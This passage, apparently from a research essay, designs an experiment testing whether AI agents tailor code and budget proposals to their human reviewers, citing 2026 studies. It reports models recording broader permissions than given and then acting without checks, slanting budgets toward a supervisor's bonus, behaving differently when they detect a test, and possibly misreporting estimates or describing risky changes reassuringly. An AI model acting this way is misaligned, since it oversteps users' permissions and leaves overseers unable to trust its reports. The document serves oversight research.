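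The problem came partly from how the models wrote their notes. After a user cleaning up files told the models to stop asking for confirmation, 93% of the notes recorded a broader permission than the user had given. In one, the model wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation" and ended with "Just proceed." In later simulated tasks with serious consequences, such notes increased how often Sonnet 4.6 acted without a necessary check, from under 1% of cases to between 66% and 81%.

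The user stays the same throughout, so this isn't a handover, but the problem could get worse when the principal changes. If the previous head once told the system not to bother him with drainage, and the system noted "leave out drainage", his successor could get plans without drainage and never know why. The harm would be greatest if the system keeps its notes by project and doesn't record whose preferences they contain.

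*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) directly tested whether behavior returns to normal after a change is reversed. Tallam gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, a written description of its character that told it to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. He then replaced this with a description that favored quick, decisive answers, let the model build up memories under it, and restored the original. Another model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style.

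| Condition | Decisive style |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 |
| New description, with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

Of the original 5-point change, 3.4 points remained, or 68%. Restoring the description had undone only about a third of the shift.

The experiment had only five test tasks, and it changed the model's self-description rather than its reviewer. It also had no comparison model that kept the original description throughout. Users kept rewarding the model for speed and confidence while it was building up memories, so a model with the original description might also have become more decisive because it remembered users who liked quick answers. That explanation would be more interesting for a change of principal, because the lasting influence would then come from the people the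 model had worked for.

Carry-over of this kind could make an AI system look less responsive than it is. Suppose a system with no memory of the old head would cut the share of parking it keeps from 80% to 55% for the new one. If old notes preserved 68% of the difference, a figure borrowed from a different kind of change and used here only as an illustration, its plans would keep 72%. A researcher would see a drop of 8 points instead of 25, and might conclude that the new head has little influence. By Nagel's definition, the retired head would still have power over the streets, because his preferences would still shape the plans.

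### From conversations to plans, budgets and code

Most experiments that change the user ask the model for an opinion, which it can change freely. An AI agent has less room to adjust its work to a reviewer, because a street plan has to fit the width of the road, a budget has to add up, and code usually has to pass tests. The reviewer may also be hard to notice in an agent's prompt, which can contain thousands of words about the task and perhaps none about her. Højmark and colleagues found that in more complex tasks, models sometimes failed to apply the preferences they had learned, and most of the study's tests were short programming exercises.

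However, agents make many small choices that nobody looks at. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks along with stored notes about a user's private habits. For example, a note that the user skims novels could lead a model to choose "quick" over "comprehensive" checking before a large update to a product catalog. With notes like this, the models changed 38–83% of the important settings for the worse, compared with 5–12% with neutral notes. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to maximize the effect. Still, the notes changed what the models did, not only what they wrote to the user.

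Data analysis is probably a better guide to how agents draft plans and budgets, because it involves a series of judgment calls that affect the final number. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that AI agents assigned opposing beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data, and many of their reports passed a review of their methods. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) found that models' conclusions moved toward goals emphasized in the prompt, even when the prompt stated no belief to agree with. An agent drafting a budget has similar freedom when it chooses a revenue forecast or decides which repairs are urgent. But these experiments varied the agent's assigned belief or goal, not a reviewer's preferences.

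Models can adjust to the person they are writing for, and agents can let irrelevant preferences affect practical work. Agents probably also adjust plans and code to a known reviewer, at least when the prompt or their notes make that reviewer's preferences clear. It is unknown how much they do this in real offices. A limited search of recent preprints found no study that rotated real human reviewers across AI agents, although companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

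Scripted users are also a poor substitute for real reviewers because their preferences never change. A head of street design who reads AI-written plans every day may come to prefer the kind the system usually writes, much as North Carolina's judges drifted toward local practice.

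## Designing a reviewer-rotation test for AI proposers

An organization that uses AI systems to draft proposals could run the missing test itself. Suppose a company's AI agents draft changes to its payment software, and one of twelve engineers must approve each change. The engineers reject about 3% of the changes. Managers want to know whether this rate is low because the agents tailor their changes to the engineers or because the engineers would approve almost anything.

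That rejection rate is realistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of requests for single actions, such as running a command, but reject 39% of the plans the AI model presents. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Inattention therefore probably explains some of the approvals, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check. The study doesn't show whether the model had also adjusted its requests to what people approve.

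The proposed design randomly assigns tasks to reviewers who are known to disagree. The agents learn who the reviewer is in only some cases, and researchers compare the drafts before anyone reviews them.

The closest existing experiment is in *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026). *Loyalty Capture* asked eight AI models, several of them small or dated by late 2026, how much an invented company should spend on a project. Two sentences in the prompt told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and the request named the same recipient. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, the company was about to miss that target, and cutting the project would save the bonus.

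When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive cut the budget by an extra 8.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor. This 3.8-point difference could be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.065), but the evidence was somewhat stronger when So and Imas combined the board and auditor groups. The placebo decision, an equipment purchase that didn't affect operating income, showed no detectable effect. In a follow-up, four models all reported to the chief executive. Their extra cut was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2 points when it went to a colleague.

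This is good evidence that a model can respond to a supervisor's interests without being told to, although three of the eight models showed no clear response. *Workerville* (2026) uses a related design that keeps the model and task fixed and changes how a human supervisor treats the agent. A company would still need to find out whether its own agents respond to its reviewers' preferences, which are less obvious than a wish for a bonus.

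### Finding reviewers who disagree

The company first has to measure what its reviewers want. Their past decisions are a poor guide, because reviewers who approve 97% of changes all have similar records.

It would be better to give all twelve engineers the same 40 old cases, with the original decisions removed. Some cases should be riskier than anything the agents normally submit, since reviewers are likely to differ on those. A few should appear twice, to show how consistent each engineer is.

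People often can't state their preferences fully, so the engineers' descriptions of their own standards may be incomplete. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) starts from this problem and compares two ways of telling an AI agent how much risk a person likes: the person's own written description, and 13 of the person's earlier choices between lotteries. Choices are also useful for selecting reviewers because they can expose an engineer who considers himself strict but approves nearly everything.

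The company then picks the four most cautious engineers and the four most permissive. The two groups should differ widely in caution, because the veto model predicts no shift between two reviewers who would both accept the agents' preferred change. With only one reviewer of each kind, a difference in the drafts could come from anything else that distinguishes the two people, such as the length of their comments. Having four in each group makes that less likely, especially if the groups are similar in seniority and expertise.

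### Assigning, naming and masking

A computer should assign each task a reviewer at random when the task enters the queue, before an agent starts on it. If a colleague takes over because the reviewer is ill, the researchers should still count the task under the original reviewer. Otherwise people could undo the random assignment by passing awkward tasks to a lenient colleague, much as defendants in South Carolina waited for a lenient judge. The reviewers should also have no contact with the agents before the first draft, so that a shift in the agents' first drafts can't be due to an order.

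A second lottery determines whether the agent learns who the reviewer is. In the named arm, the prompt includes the reviewer's name and, say, her last 20 reviews, because a name alone is useless to an agent that knows nothing about her. In the masked arm, the agent learns only that an engineer will review the change, and the prompt includes 20 reviews by various people. That keeps the two prompts about equally long and makes the masked one look less odd.

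Naming the reviewer and telling the agent to disregard her isn't enough. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested instructions to disregard information on two models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore these details moved its answers further from the ones it gave when it didn't have them. The average distance, measured in log-odds of a "yes", rose from 3.85 to 4.64. Telling it to estimate what it would have said without the details raised the distance to 9.24.

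In 60 disputes between the user and somebody else, GPT-4.1 normally favored the user, but it favored the other person when told not to be sycophantic. An agent told to disregard a cautious reviewer might likewise overcorrect and draft something riskier than it would have drafted with no particular reviewer in mind.

Real masking requires a fresh session that never contained the reviewer's name. Christian and Mazor let the models see the answer of such a "blinded" copy before giving their own. This worked much better than instructions, but GPT-4.1 still followed the copy more often when the copy agreed with the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). For the masked arm, researchers should use the blinded copy's draft without letting an informed copy revise it.

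### Recording and scoring the drafts

The company's software should save each draft automatically before the reviewer sees it. A draft saved after the review reflects both the proposer's anticipation of the reviewer and its response to criticism, which can be large. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) studied five Gemini models that received a mistaken complaint after judging a code change correctly. In one set of tasks, they abandoned the correct judgment 9% to 28% of the time. This almost never happened if the model had written down its claims, evidence and confidence before reading the complaint. Writing them down after reading it helped very little.

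That makes early records valuable, but asking an agent to write such a checklist could change how it drafts. The researchers should rely on the saved drafts or require the checklist in both arms.

Later drafts are worth saving too. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models become more sycophantic when they get more turns, feedback and chances to revise. A test of first drafts alone could therefore underestimate how far the final proposals shift toward the reviewer's preferences.

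Independent engineers then rate the saved drafts. In the example, they would call a change high-risk if it could interrupt payments and would be hard to reverse. They shouldn't know which reviewer or arm a draft came from, so the researchers have to remove names and phrases such as "in line with your usual preference". In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers likewise rated research proposals by AI agents alongside published papers without knowing which was which. Two people should rate each draft, at least in a pilot. So and Imas's human coders agreed almost perfectly with the automatic scores, but they were mostly reading off a dollar amount. Engineers will find it harder to agree on risk.

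The proposer should also answer a few factual questions in each draft, such as how many customers the change affects, how long the service will be down, and which tests fail. The correct answers don't depend on the reviewer's tolerance for risk. Researchers can check some of these answers by running the change in a test environment, which is better than asking whether the estimates seem reasonable.

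Errors can go in either direction. An agent might give a cautious reviewer a low estimate of the downtime to get the change approved, or a high one because she tends to worry. Opposite errors on different tasks could cancel out in the average, so researchers should measure the size of the errors as well.

### Reruns, memory and unannounced swaps

Researchers can also start several copies of an agent from the same files and instructions, change only the reviewer's details, and compare the drafts. One draft, chosen at random, goes to a real reviewer, and the others stay in an isolated copy of the company's systems.

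As Christian and Mazor point out, this can reveal bias in a single decision, which is impossible with people. One pair of drafts isn't enough, though, because most AI systems vary their output even when the prompt is identical. If an agent proposes a high-risk change in 9 of 20 runs for the permissive reviewer and 2 of 20 for the cautious one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Reruns also let researchers study memory separately. Some copies should start with no notes, so that any adjustment comes from the current prompt. Others should keep notes from a month of work for either a cautious or a permissive reviewer, then draft for the same new reviewer. If the two groups' drafts differ, the old reviewers still have influence through the notes, as the experiments with stored preferences suggest they might.

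Comparing announced and unannounced changes of reviewer helps separate anticipation from learning by rejection. For a month, two groups of agents submit drafts to the same person, whom the prompt calls only "the reviewer". A colleague with different preferences then takes over. The first group gets a notice of the change with examples of the new reviewer's decisions, while the second group gets no notice.

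If the agents anticipate the new reviewer's preferences, the first group's drafts should shift before she comments, and the second group's only afterward. An earlier shift in the second group would suggest that the agents found out about her some other way, or that something else changed at the same time. If neither group shifts until she starts rejecting drafts, her influence works through vetoes.

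### A worked example

Suppose the company runs the basic test with 200 different tasks in each of four cells. The raters classify these shares of the drafts as high-risk:

| | Cautious reviewer | Permissive reviewer | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer named | 30% | 42% | 12 points | 4.8 |
| Reviewer masked | 36% | 37% | 1 point | 4.8 |

The standard error of the named gap is √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.42 × 0.58/200), or about 0.048. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21 points, so the agents seem to draft riskier changes for permissive reviewers.

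The evidence that masking removes the effect is inconclusive. The masked gap is only 1 point, but its interval runs from about −8 to +10 points. The right comparison is the difference between the masked and unmasked gaps, which is 11 points with a standard error of 6.8 and an interval from about −2 to +24.

In the masked arm, the agents should know nothing about the reviewer, so a gap there can come only from chance or from clues in the task. The gap in the named arm reflects those clues plus whatever the agents learned from the name and past reviews. Subtracting the masked gap from the named gap isolates the effect of naming the reviewer.

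To plan a larger test, the researchers can adapt a formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 11 points at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks per cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.58 + 0.36 × 0.64 + 0.37 × 0.63) / 0.11² ≈ 600.

That is 2,400 tasks in all. With 200 per cell, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 37%. If the true difference were half as large, the company would need about 2,400 tasks per cell. Detecting just the named gap of 12 points takes about 250 tasks in each of the two named cells.

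Running every task through all four conditions reduces the number of tasks needed, because the researchers can compare drafts of the same task and it no longer matters that some tasks are riskier than others. If the correlation between any two drafts of the same task is 0.5, about 300 tasks are enough instead of 2,400, though each needs four drafts. Repeating each condition also lets the test detect smaller differences. In Miller's example, which compares two models on 198 questions, sampling each answer ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

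However, repetition can't replace a variety of tasks. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) points out that repeated queries to one model aren't independent observations. A thousand drafts of one change would reveal a lot about that change but very little about the rest of the agents' work.

The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against with fewer than a few hundred data points. The approximation is adequate for shares between 30% and 42% of 200 drafts, but it would be poor for rejections, since a 3% rejection rate produces only about six rejections per cell.

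### What each result would mean

If the agents draft safer changes for cautious reviewers but give everyone the same downtime estimates, the low rejection rate partly reflects anticipatory compliance, and reviewers have more influence than the record suggests. The company may want this if it has left the choice between speed and safety to the reviewer. But the riskiest changes then go to the reviewers least likely to stop them. A company that wants one standard for all its payment software should write it into the agents' instructions rather than rely on each reviewer's taste.

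A small test that finds no significant difference between the estimates hasn't shown that they are the same, so the claim that facts are stable needs its own evidence. Before the test, the researchers should decide how large a difference would matter, such as two minutes of downtime. They should then check whether the confidence interval excludes a difference that large.

If both the proposals and the downtime estimates change with the reviewer, the agents are pandering, and the reviewers can't rely on the figures they use to decide. The company could have one copy of the agent produce the estimates without knowing who the reviewer is, and lock them before a second copy learns the reviewer's identity and drafts the change.

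**Neither tracked.** This result may mean that the agents follow their own standards, that all the reviewers are willing to accept what the agents prefer, or that the agents don't know what the reviewers want. Researchers can check the last explanation by asking a separate copy to predict each reviewer's decisions on the 40 old cases, though accurate predictions wouldn't guarantee that the agents use what they know. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that AI negotiators worked out the other side's preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals as a result.

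If the agents don't adjust and rejections are still rare, the company should next check whether the reviewers read the changes. It could insert a few clearly dangerous changes, with a safeguard that prevents them from running, as in the study of Claude Code. Reviewers who approve those probably aren't reading much.

**If the agents track the reviewer only when the reviewer is named**, this would show that they respond to what they know about the reviewer and that masking stops them from doing so. The company could then mask reviewers wherever it wants a uniform standard and name them where their judgment should count. The worked example suggests this result, but 200 tasks per cell are too few to establish it. If a larger test found a gap in the masked arm too, the most likely cause would be clues in the tasks.

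### Ways the test could mislead

Such clues are easy to leave behind. If one engineer usually reviews the refund code, an agent with access to the project's history may guess who will review the next refund change. Wording can also identify people. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), earlier research has firmly established that language models can infer personal attributes from text. The researchers can test for remaining clues by giving a separate copy of the agent the masked prompt and asking whether the reviewer is cautious or permissive. The masking has failed if the copy is right much more than half the time.

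The agents may also recognize that they are in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the models were asked, this doesn't show how often they consider the possibility unprompted.

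It is unclear how much this recognition changes what models do, though *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls such awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". In *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling simulated robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. But the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes experiments that changed the reasoning directly. In one, adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on models' answers.

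Using real tasks from the normal queue is the best protection against the proposer suspecting a test. If it suspects one equally often under cautious and permissive reviewers, its drafts may be more careful overall, but the suspicion is unlikely to create a gap between the two conditions. The greater danger is a prompt that draws attention to the reviewer's preferences. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating their grader's preferences in the prompt partly for this reason. Showing the proposer ordinary past reviews should raise less suspicion than telling it that the reviewer likes risky changes.

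Treating related tasks as independent can make the results look more certain than they are. Suppose the 200 tasks in each cell come from 20 projects with ten tasks each, and the lottery assigns whole projects to reviewers. A correlation of just 0.1 between tasks in the same project raises the standard error of the named gap from 4.8 to 6.6, and the 12-point gap is no longer statistically significant. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles this by resampling whole groups of tasks instead of single ones.

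Such corrections work poorly when there are few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual methods then give standard errors that are too small, and that pilot studies are often too small to estimate the correlation well. Assigning reviewers task by task within each project avoids much of the problem. But there are still only eight reviewers, and a result that depends on one of them is weak evidence about cautious reviewers in general.

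Reviewers' standards can also drift. The testers in the Claude Code study refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A cautious engineer may therefore be permissive by late afternoon, and the agents may learn from the decisions she makes when tired. The researchers should repeat some of the 40 cases during the test to see whether the two groups still differ. The raters also need short sessions, with drafts from all four cells in random order. All the cells should run during the same weeks because the AI model's supplier may update it.

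The hardest problem is that the agents may have learned to win approval without learning to do what the reviewer wants. An agent could propose the same risky change to a cautious reviewer but describe it more reassuringly. If the description also convinces the raters, they will score the draft as safer, and the researchers will think the agent changed what it proposed when it changed only the description.

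Evidence that ordinary training produces this skill is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that training on human preferences made models better at convincing people who had 3 to 10 minutes to check each answer, but did not make the models correct more often. However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, found that the original training had cut off the reading passages so early that most questions were unanswerable. When they supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the original experiments, without human judges, and still consider the risk plausible.

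Researchers can keep the agent's description of a change from swaying the raters by having some of them judge the code without it, and by running the changes in a test environment. If drafts written for cautious reviewers look safer only when raters can read the description, the agents probably tailored the description and not the change.

### What rotation costs

Random assignment sometimes sends a change to an engineer who doesn't know that part of the software. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) describes a related trade-off between giving reviews to the most knowledgeable developers, who often have too much work already, and spreading reviews around, which teaches more people about the code and helps when somebody leaves. The company can reduce mismatches by drawing only from engineers qualified for each task, although this leaves fewer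 possible pairs of cautious and permissive reviewers.

Rating alone takes 800 hours of staff time if two raters each spend ten minutes on each of 2,400 drafts. Masking also prevents the agent and the reviewer from clearing up a misunderstanding before the first draft, so some tasks will need more revisions.

The lottery also creates a safety risk, because it will send some dangerous changes to permissive reviewers. A second engineer could check every high-risk change before it takes effect. The same people should do these checks in all four cells, or the agents might adjust to the second reviewer instead of the first. The most critical changes should stay out of the lottery, so the results may not apply to them.

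The company could start with reruns alone, which require no change to anyone's job and put no payments at risk. It could take 300 past tasks, draft each one under all four conditions in an isolated environment, and have people rate a sample of the drafts. If the reruns show a clear gap, the company can then run a smaller rotation with real reviewers to test whether the gap also appears in daily work, where reviewers comment on drafts and may gradually change their standards.
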